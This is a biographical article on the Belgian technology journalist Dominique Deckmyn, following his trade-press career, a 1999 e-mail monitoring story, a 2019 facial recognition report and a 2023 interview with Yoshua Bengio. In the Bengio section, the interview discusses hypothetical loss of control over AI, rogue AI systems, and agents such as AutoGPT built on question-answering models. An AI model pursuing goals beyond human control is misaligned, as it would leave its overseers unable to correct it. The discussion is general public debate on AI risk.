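# Dominique Deckmyn, technology journalist at De Standaard

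## How did Dominique Deckmyn come to cover technology for De Standaard?

Dominique Deckmyn is a Belgian journalist who writes about technology for De Standaard, a Dutch-language daily newspaper. He came to it from the trade press: papers and magazines for people who work in one industry, in his case computing. He worked for computer titles in Belgium and the United States, and then spent eight years at a Belgian magazine publisher before he joined the newspaper. (The Flemish politician Johan Deckmyn is a different person.)

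De Standaard first appeared in December 1918 as a conservative Catholic paper and has since given up its ties to the Christian Democrats. The group behind it went bankrupt in 1976, and the businessman André Leysen set up a new company, renamed Corelio in 2006, to rescue its titles. Sanoma's *Fact Sheet Corelio* (2011) gives De Standaard 360,000 readers a day and ranks it as the biggest quality newspaper in Flanders. Sanoma, a Finnish media group, had joint projects with Corelio, so this is a partner's description. Paid circulation was lower than readership, at about 98,000 in 2009. Corelio's more popular daily, Het Nieuwsblad, reached over a million people.

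De Standaard's present publisher, Mediahuis, dates from 2013, when Corelio joined forces with Concentra, with which it already shared a printing business. The Belgian Competition Authority's official case record, *13-CC-03-BMA Corelio Concentra Mediahuis*, lists Corelio as the buyer and Concentra as the seller. The authority approved the deal in the first phase of its review, with commitments from the companies.

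### Education and first jobs

Most of the following information about Deckmyn's career comes from me.sh's *Dominique Deckmyn*, a profile with no author or date. It reads like a machine-written summary of a CV, combining a list of jobs with a good deal of praise. The list is probably more reliable than the praise, since other sources confirm some of it.

According to the profile, Deckmyn has a master's degree from the University of Antwerp and did postgraduate studies at the Université catholique de Louvain. The profile gives no years for either and no subject for the Antwerp degree. It has a line about Deckmyn deepening his understanding of journalism and communication at Louvain, which could refer to the name of a course but could just as easily be padding.

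Deckmyn's first listed job was as a journalist at Computerpress. He was then news editor at Riverland Publications and at VNU Business Publications, before becoming VNU's US reporter, covering the American market and its technology. None of these jobs is dated. The only known dates from the period are 1993, when he began using the web for work, and 1998, when he moved into online reporting.

VNU, a large Dutch publisher, set up its business publications division in 1977, according to Buziaulane's *30 years to change the face of VNU* (2006). That blog post dates from the day the investment firm 3i was due to sign its purchase of the division for a reported 320 million euros. The division mainly published for the computer industry, and also ran websites and exhibitions. According to the Dutch site inct, it competed fiercely with the American publisher IDG in the 1980s, and its international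 network of computer papers had problems. For example, the London management was unwilling to supply articles to the other papers at a network price. VNU had little part in bringing the internet to the Netherlands around 1995. If the profile's date is right, Deckmyn had by then been working with the web for about two years.

### Computerworld

Deckmyn next worked for IDG, which was on the other side of that contest. It published Computerworld, an American weekly that called itself the newspaper for IT leaders. The profile lists him as a senior writer there, again without dates, but the weekly's own staff list in its issue of 18 October 1999 has his name under "Reporters" (Computerworld, 1999). He covered e-mail, groupware (software for working together over a network), workflow, and document and knowledge management. Computerworld's reporters also covered particular industries as customers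 of technology, and Deckmyn's were food processors and their suppliers. His telephone number was two digits away from that of the West Coast bureau chief, in the same Californian area code, so he almost certainly worked from that bureau.

The same issue has a front-page story by Deckmyn, "More Managers Monitor E-mail", which gives a fair idea of his work in those years. Computerworld had surveyed 75 IT managers at companies with 500 or more employees. About 31% already used monitoring software, either regularly or for spot checks, and 21% of the rest planned to install it the following year.

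The software scanned messages for troublesome words, then either blocked a suspect message or sent a copy to a reviewer. Managers who used it told Computerworld that they wanted to protect their companies' intellectual property and guard against lawsuits. A chart with the article included a question about the top two reasons to monitor staff. The possible answers were legal liability, leaks of corporate secrets, racial or sexual harassment by e-mail, compliance with official rules such as those on insider trading, and personal use of the mail system.

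Deckmyn used two companies as examples. Jeff LePage ran information systems at American Fast Freight, a trucking company in Washington State with 330 employees. When he first installed the software, he found that probably 30% of the e-mail passing through the company's servers was unrelated to work, and most of that was jokes. A year later the program was catching two or three improper messages a week, and LePage only had to check it briefly once a week. He was happy with it, but warned that it used a lot of processing power and could take months to tune. At the film studio 20th Century Fox, the main worry was that ideas for films might leak. Jeff Uslan, who managed information protection there, also felt he should protect employees from hate mail.

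Michael Overly, a Los Angeles lawyer, gives the strongest opinions in the piece. He thought that monitoring would have prevented most of the recent court cases in which e-mail was used as evidence. He called random checks, and checks made only after a complaint, "incredibly ineffective". He even thought that courts might one day find a company negligent for not using monitoring software. A box beside the story lists his advice for a company e-mail policy: tell employees that the computers belong to the company and are for business only, define what is appropriate, warn them that all mail may be monitored, and explain that they can lose their jobs for violations.

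The figures give limited support to Deckmyn's opening claim that the tide was turning toward "systematic monitoring". About 23 of the 75 managers (31%) had the software, and about 11 of the rest (21%) planned to get it. Even if all 11 had gone ahead, fewer than half of the companies would have had it. Deckmyn also reported that most of the companies checked e-mail only when someone had reported an irregularity and that another 35% made random checks, which leaves under 15% for anything systematic. There is no earlier survey to compare with, so the evidence for a trend is the managers' plans and the word of Joan Feldman, whose firm, Computer Forensics, retrieved e-mail for lawsuits and who said she was seeing more of the software in use.

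The sample of 75 managers is small. Even if Computerworld had chosen them at random, the 31% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and Computerworld doesn't explain in the article how it chose them.

Salon's *Your boss may be monitoring your e-mail* (December 1999) gives a higher figure, 45% of major US companies, from a survey by the American Management Association. The association counted the storage and review of voice mail, computer files, telephone calls and video of employees at work as well as e-mail, while Deckmyn's 31% covers only e-mail software. Still, the subject was clearly topical. In October, the month of Deckmyn's story, Xerox had fired 40 people for breaking its computer rules.

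In the article, Deckmyn quoted only employers' managers and people who advised employers, not employees or privacy campaigners. That is unsurprising in a paper for IT managers, who had to decide whether to buy the software and then make it work.

### Minoc and its magazines

According to the profile, Deckmyn founded and edited two magazines, Smart Business Strategies and IT Professional, between 2000 and 2008. Both belonged to Minoc Business Press, a Belgian publisher of computer magazines, where he was editor in chief. If 2000 is correct, he left Computerworld within about a year of the e-mail story.

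Hans De Loore founded Minoc, according to the Native Advertising Institute's *Hans De Loore*, a short biography. Its publications included Clickx, PC Magazine, the news site ZDNet and, for companies, Smart Business Strategies. Minoc added IT Professional, a journal for people who make decisions about a company's computing, in the spring of 2006, according to Zonebourse's *Michel Mol*, a page about Minoc's comptroller whose description of the firm is mostly advertising copy from around 2009. Deckmyn therefore cannot have launched both Smart Business Strategies and IT Professional in 2000. The profile's dates must cover his whole time at Minoc, and Smart Business Strategies presumably came first.

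Minoc also claimed that the electronic editions of these two magazines were the first in Belgium to be published in a truly digital format. That claim fits the profile's description of Deckmyn as an editor who liked to try new channels and was still looking for the best way to combine print, websites, e-mail, blogs and podcasts.

Smart Business Strategies had different readers from Computerworld. William Visterin, another editor-in-chief of the magazine, worked on it when it was a monthly called Smart Business. According to Fonds Pascal Decroos' *William Visterin*, it aimed to bring a company's whole management team together around computing so that its members "could speak the same language". If that was already the aim in Deckmyn's time, he had moved from writing for specialists to explaining technology to people who ran businesses, which is much closer to writing for a general newspaper.

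For a time, Corelio owned both Minoc and De Standaard. After Corelio bought Minoc, De Loore ran custom publishing (magazines and other material made for paying clients), first for Corelio and later for Mediahuis. De Loore's biography doesn't date the sale, but Corelio owned magazines for the computing sector in April 2011, when Sanoma listed "niche magazines for ICT and expats" among Corelio's divisions.

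The Dutch publisher HUB Uitgevers took over Minoc on 1 July 2011, as Huijzer reported in *HUB Uitgevers breidt uit naar België* (2011), and Corelio took a minority stake in HUB. By then Minoc's range also included newspaper supplements, the photography title Shoot and the business brand BusinessmeetsIT. Minoc still had both of Deckmyn's former titles, with IT Professional in the form of a website, IT-Professional.be. HUB had earlier taken over brands from VNU, so it now owned titles from two of Deckmyn's former employers.

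There is no evidence in Deckmyn's profile or in De Loore's biography that the purchase led to Deckmyn's move from the magazines to the newspaper. Without a date for the sale, it is unclear which came first.

### De Standaard Online and the return to reporting

The profile lists Deckmyn as a manager at De Standaard Online, the newspaper's internet arm, under Corelio. He held the job for two years. If he went there straight from Minoc, where his job ended in 2008, he stayed until about 2010.

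He then went back to reporting because, according to the profile, he found that his real passion lay there and not in management. This may well be true, and it would fit with his having spent most of his working life as a reporter or editor. But the explanation is an unsigned paraphrase, with no supporting statement from Deckmyn himself.

Deckmyn's profile describes his present job in two ways. The line under his name is in Dutch, "Technologie-journalist bij De Standaard" (technology journalist at De Standaard), while the English text further down places him on the paper's media desk. Both can be true, since a journalist on the media desk can cover technology. The Dutch line is probably closer to Deckmyn's own words, because everything around it is in English and a machine summary would have had little reason to invent it.

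An outside source links Deckmyn to technology coverage at De Standaard, at least up to 2020. The University of Vienna's catalogue of publications in the philosophy of technology lists two De Standaard pieces with the names of Deckmyn and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh: *Als je leven in handen van algoritmes ligt* ("When your life is in the hands of algorithms", 2019) and *We moeten durven kiezen voor ethische technologie* ("We must dare to choose ethical technology", 2020).

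The profile is undated but probably comes from the 2020s. It credits Deckmyn with over 30 years of reporting on technology, which places it in that decade unless he started long before 1993, when he was using the web for work. It calls him a "former columnist" at De Standaard, so his column had ended by the time of writing, but he was still reporting. There are no start or end dates for the column or for his work as a self-employed cartoonist and illustrator, which the profile also lists.

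## What has Deckmyn written and said about technology and AI?

The University of Vienna's catalogue lists two De Standaard pieces under the names Coeckelbergh and Deckmyn. Both are almost certainly Deckmyn's interviews with Mark Coeckelbergh, who teaches philosophy of technology at Vienna. Coeckelbergh's public list of his interviews includes "We must dare to choose ethical technology" as an interview with Deckmyn, dated 27 April 2020. The evidence for "When your life is in the hands of algorithms" is a little weaker. The list includes an interview about AI ethics for De Standaard on 21 February 2019, which matches the piece's newspaper and month, but it gives no title or interviewer.

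Neither piece is in Coeckelbergh's separate list of *opinion articles*, which includes articles he co-wrote. The catalogue also credits an article on facial recognition to Coeckelbergh, Deckmyn and Vanhecke (2019), but the newspaper byline lists only the two journalists, who quoted Coeckelbergh as one of several experts.

The titles could be mistaken for Deckmyn's own opinions. "We must dare to choose ethical technology" is probably Coeckelbergh's phrase, or an editor's paraphrase of him, so it isn't evidence of what Deckmyn thinks. The interview may well have been about the pandemic, since the next day another Flemish paper, De Morgen, ran an interview with Coeckelbergh under a headline describing "corona tech" as a social experiment.

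Deckmyn went back to Coeckelbergh at least twice more, in April 2021 about the European Union's draft law on AI and in August 2025 about a subject that Coeckelbergh's list doesn't include. Coeckelbergh was an obvious source on the draft law because he had been in the group of experts that advised the European Commission on AI.

### Police cameras and facial recognition

In the article *Hoe gaan we om met gezichtsherkenning?* ("How do we deal with facial recognition?"), published on 12 October 2019, Vanhecke and Deckmyn asked why anyone should still have scruples about a technology that already existed and that police forces were eager to use.

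They began in Kortrijk, where the police and the city had paid 106,961 euros for Briefcam, an Israeli program that analyses surveillance footage. The local force had 185 cameras and was training about forty of its three hundred staff to use the software. An officer chooses features from a menu, such as short white trousers, and the program picks out everyone who matches. From hours of footage of one street on one day in September, it extracted 1,463 "objects", meaning people and vehicles, which it could condense into a video of perhaps twenty minutes. The program doesn't flag suspicious behaviour, so the person watching has to spot it.

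The police spokesman said several times that this was not facial recognition, which the force didn't use because the law forbade it. But Briefcam can recognise faces, and so could the version in Kortrijk. RTS, the Belgian company that installed it, had to change the user rights to keep that function out of use. An RTS employee said the company's suppliers assumed that everybody already wanted facial recognition. The two reporters concluded that the change made the software hardly any less powerful, and that keeping an eye on people had never seemed so easy.

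The federal police had gone further at Brussels Airport, where they set up a facial recognition project after the attacks of March 2016. Such a system needs two databases to find wanted criminals among travellers. One holds the facial data of the wanted people, which was legal. The other holds the facial data of everyone who walks past the cameras, so the police were temporarily storing data about many people who had never committed a crime. That broke the rules on whose data they could keep, and they had to stop the project in a hurry in September 2019.

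Philippe Van Linthout, co-chairman of the association of Belgian investigating judges, thought the police could still use facial recognition in some cases. He distinguished between constantly scanning a square to see who is there, which the law didn't allow, and looking for one person in a crowd as part of a criminal investigation. If the police knew a man was walking around with a bomb in his rucksack, he argued, facial recognition would intrude less on people's privacy than stopping everyone on the square for an identity check.

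Vanhecke and Deckmyn noted that to find one man, the system still has to scan everybody else, which might mean building a database of them for a very short time. Much the same problem had ended the airport project. They left the legal question open and called police use of the technology a dark grey area.

They also doubted how well it would work. Pieter De Crem, the outgoing interior minister, wanted to change the law so that the airport project could restart, and had told parliament that facial recognition was "essential" against terrorism and organised crime. The reporters cited Bart Preneel, a computer scientist at KU Leuven, who said that the people the police most want to find know how to avoid such software. He expected an arms race between its developers and people in disguise. He also described a hypothetical system that wrongly flagged a hundred travellers a day at the airport as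 terrorists, with one officer to check the alerts. The police would probably be very happy with that, but the travellers would not. Since real terrorists are rare, nearly every alert would be a mistake. The reporters added that false matches were even more common for people with dark skin, because developers trained the algorithms on photographs of white people.

Frank Schuermans, of the body that supervises police data in Belgium, doubted that anyone could stop the technology and wanted good rules and controls for it. He complained that the police too often adopted a powerful tool first and worried about protecting the data afterwards. Coeckelbergh was stricter, and would accept facial recognition only if there was no other way to guarantee safety, and then only if the police told people about it and limited it to a certain time and place. His main fear was that people would gradually get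 used to it. Cameras that read number plates were already on the roads, and with some extra technology they could read faces too.

So this article, unlike Deckmyn's 1999 Computerworld story about e-mail monitoring, gives critics of surveillance plenty of space. Because the byline is shared, it is impossible to tell how much of that was Deckmyn's doing. A short box about private use is signed "dod", which are probably his initials. According to the box, shopping centres and companies also used software like Briefcam, but European privacy law set very strict conditions for recognising faces in public places, and most experts thought such recognition required the explicit consent of everyone involved.

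European law has since moved towards Van Linthout's position. In *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces?*, an opinion piece also published in De Standaard, Van Brakel writes that the police may use live facial recognition to search for a terrorist, or for someone wanted for drug trafficking, once their country has passed its own legislation. Finding a drug trafficker is much less urgent than finding a man with a bomb in his rucksack. Van Brakel worries that once a country has such legislation, the cameras can be installed widely, even if the police switch the function on only under specific conditions.

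### The interview with Yoshua Bengio

Deckmyn's longest available piece on AI is *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* ("I did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough"; Deckmyn, 2023), an interview by video link with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. It appeared in the issue of 1 July 2023 as the first in a series called "Zieners" ("Seers"), about thinkers who might help readers understand a changing world. Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for helping to develop deep learning, the branch of AI behind most of the field's breakthroughs since 2010.

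At the time, ChatGPT was seven months old. It ran on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and a more capable model, GPT-4, had just come out. Bengio had begun working on the idea twenty years earlier by training neural networks (programs loosely inspired by brain cells) on small collections of text. In 2014 researchers added an "attention mechanism", which helps a model use context. In Bengio's university lab, this worked only slightly better than existing systems. Google then got far better results by building a larger network and training it on more data. Bengio told Deckmyn that the method hardly needed to change, and that the networks got amazingly better when people made them bigger and trained them for longer.

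Deckmyn asked Bengio what exactly had surprised him in 2023. Bengio said he had expected the models to fail on new questions, however much text they had learned from, but they mostly didn't. He also said that AI had passed the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person exchanging typed messages with it can't tell it from a human. Deckmyn asked whether he really thought ChatGPT would pass. Bengio conceded that it wouldn't officially, but said that people were seeing it pass in practice.

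This had changed his view of when superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses human intelligence, might arrive. A year earlier he would have said in 20 to 100 years, but he now said 5 to 20, or between 2028 and 2043. He thought researchers broadly understood what the models still lacked and might fix all of it in three to five years. He admitted that something fundamental might be missing that nobody had noticed, and said he would welcome that because it would give people more time to adapt. Because he gave Deckmyn no calculation for either range and had changed his estimate so much within a year, the new one is better read as a sign of how much ChatGPT had shaken him than as a precise forecast.

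#### AI without goals

Deckmyn asked Bengio whether systems like GPT-4 could be made safe. Bengio said the problem was less in their design than in how developers trained them. He said one solution was to make sure they had no agency, which Deckmyn explained to readers as the capacity to take initiative. Such a system would have no notion of a goal or plan of its own. It would only try to understand how the world works and use that knowledge to help people answer questions.

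Deckmyn raised a good counterexample, GPT-4. It had seemed to be such a system because it only answered questions, but then AutoGPT turned ChatGPT into a kind of assistant that acted on its own. Deckmyn asked whether that was what Bengio meant by agency. Bengio said it was, and explained that the conversion is easy. An agent only needs to know which available action will best serve its goal. It can get that answer from a system that answers questions, then carry out the action.

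This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a model without goals stays harmless only until somebody connects it to a program that supplies them, and AutoGPT's makers had done that within months. Bengio had granted the general point earlier in the interview. He was convinced that there were ways to build safe AI, but he said that anyone who knew how to build it would also know how to build the dangerous kind, and that preventing this was a political question. Deckmyn didn't connect the two answers and instead asked whether AutoGPT was dangerous. Bengio said it wasn't yet, since nobody had put much work into it and ChatGPT wasn't that clever, but that it could be with a model one step better than GPT-4, "GPT-5 or something".

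#### Companies and governments

Several of Deckmyn's questions were about people and firms. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, was openly warning of great dangers and asking for regulation, and Deckmyn asked how sincere he was. Bengio said he didn't know Altman well enough to answer. He said Altman seemed sincere, but that it didn't sound very coherent to call for regulation and then say no one could comply with the European law.

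Deckmyn also asked Bengio whether OpenAI had been irresponsible to release ChatGPT before anyone else released something similar. Bengio didn't answer directly. He believed that the company had at first been determined to deal with the risks, including loss of control. He had read that commercial pressure might have weakened that resolve, but he couldn't say for certain.

Bengio feared that the AI Act, the European law then in preparation, would be too unwieldy for such a fast-changing technology. He wanted a regulator that could update its rules quickly when new dangers appeared, and he found interesting a Canadian bill that divided the work flexibly between the law and the regulator. But legislators had drafted both texts before ChatGPT and the debate about losing control of AI, so both needed more safeguards.

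The AI Act did become law, and the EU has already amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed several of the original deadlines. *brAInfood* (2026), published by the Belgian data and society centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, set out the new timeline for organisations that August. Changing deadlines is not the same as creating the fast-moving regulator Bengio had in mind.

In March 2023 Bengio had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. Asked whether a pause would help, he told Deckmyn, "Yes, but it won't happen," and added that he had known this before the letter came out. He was still pleased with the letter because it had started a discussion. He now wanted something closer to Hinton's suggestion that developers spend as much on making AI safe and protecting the public as on improving the algorithms. He said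 AI researchers couldn't do this alone and would need lawyers, ethicists and specialists in cybersecurity and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

#### Disagreement and doubt

Deckmyn said that LeCun saw no point in worrying about superintelligence because it was still so far off. Bengio thought this was a misreading. As he understood it, LeCun agreed that AI was on course to become smarter than people, and not a century from now, though perhaps a little later than Bengio expected. Bengio said LeCun wasn't worried because he thought people would be able to solve the problem when it came up. Deckmyn asked, "And you don't think so?" Bengio replied that the stakes were far too high not to be as careful as possible. Bengio's correction of Deckmyn was probably the most useful in the interview, because it moved the dispute from dates, on which the two men were fairly close, to whether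 safety work could wait.

They also agreed that even if some countries slowed down, others would not, so people would probably need AI systems to protect them against rogue ones. Bengio compared this with nuclear weapons, which are dangerous but which countries feel they need once another country is building them. He did not like this conclusion and said, "we need those systems, but at the same time we don't want them".

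Near the end, Deckmyn asked whether governments still had time to act. Anyone could already download open-source models and develop them further, and he suggested that nobody could stop that now. Bengio answered that the existing models were too stupid to be really dangerous, although people could use them for disinformation. He said the great dangers were still some years away, so it wasn't too late, but lawmakers would have to move much faster than they had on climate change. His answer applied to the models of 2023 and left open what governments should do after a developer released a more capable model to everyone, which was the harder part of the question.

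The headline comes from Bengio's regrets. He said people had known about these dangers for ten or twenty years, but researchers like him had dismissed them as too remote to work on. He suspected the reason was psychological, since it is hard to see something that conflicts so directly with the goal you are working towards. Deckmyn asked if Bengio now found his own research dangerous and remarked that he really seemed to be struggling with it, and Bengio agreed that he was struggling.

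Throughout his career he had believed that AI researchers should imitate human intelligence, but he now thought this was a mistake. Machines are in essence immortal because they can copy their code and state, so a machine built to resemble a person might amount to a new and dangerous species. By his count, humans had driven about a thousand species to extinction in the last few centuries because the animals were in the way of more land or money, not because people wanted them dead. He did not think it would be better never to reach superintelligence, since it might help with disease, climate change and poverty if people could reach it safely, but at that moment nobody knew how.

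#### What the questions reveal

The questions show that Deckmyn thought it important to ask who was responsible, whether the experts agreed, and whether the proposed remedies would work, but they don't show what he believed. Interviewers routinely raise objections they don't share, to see how well the other person can answer them. Deckmyn cited researchers who expected superintelligence much later than Bengio did, which implied that the danger was remote, but he also suggested that it was too late to stop open-source models, which implied that the danger was already out of hand.

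He comes closest to an opinion in his introduction, where he calls the developments of the previous months "astonishing". His former column would be better evidence of his views, but me.sh contains no details of individual instalments or what he argued in them.
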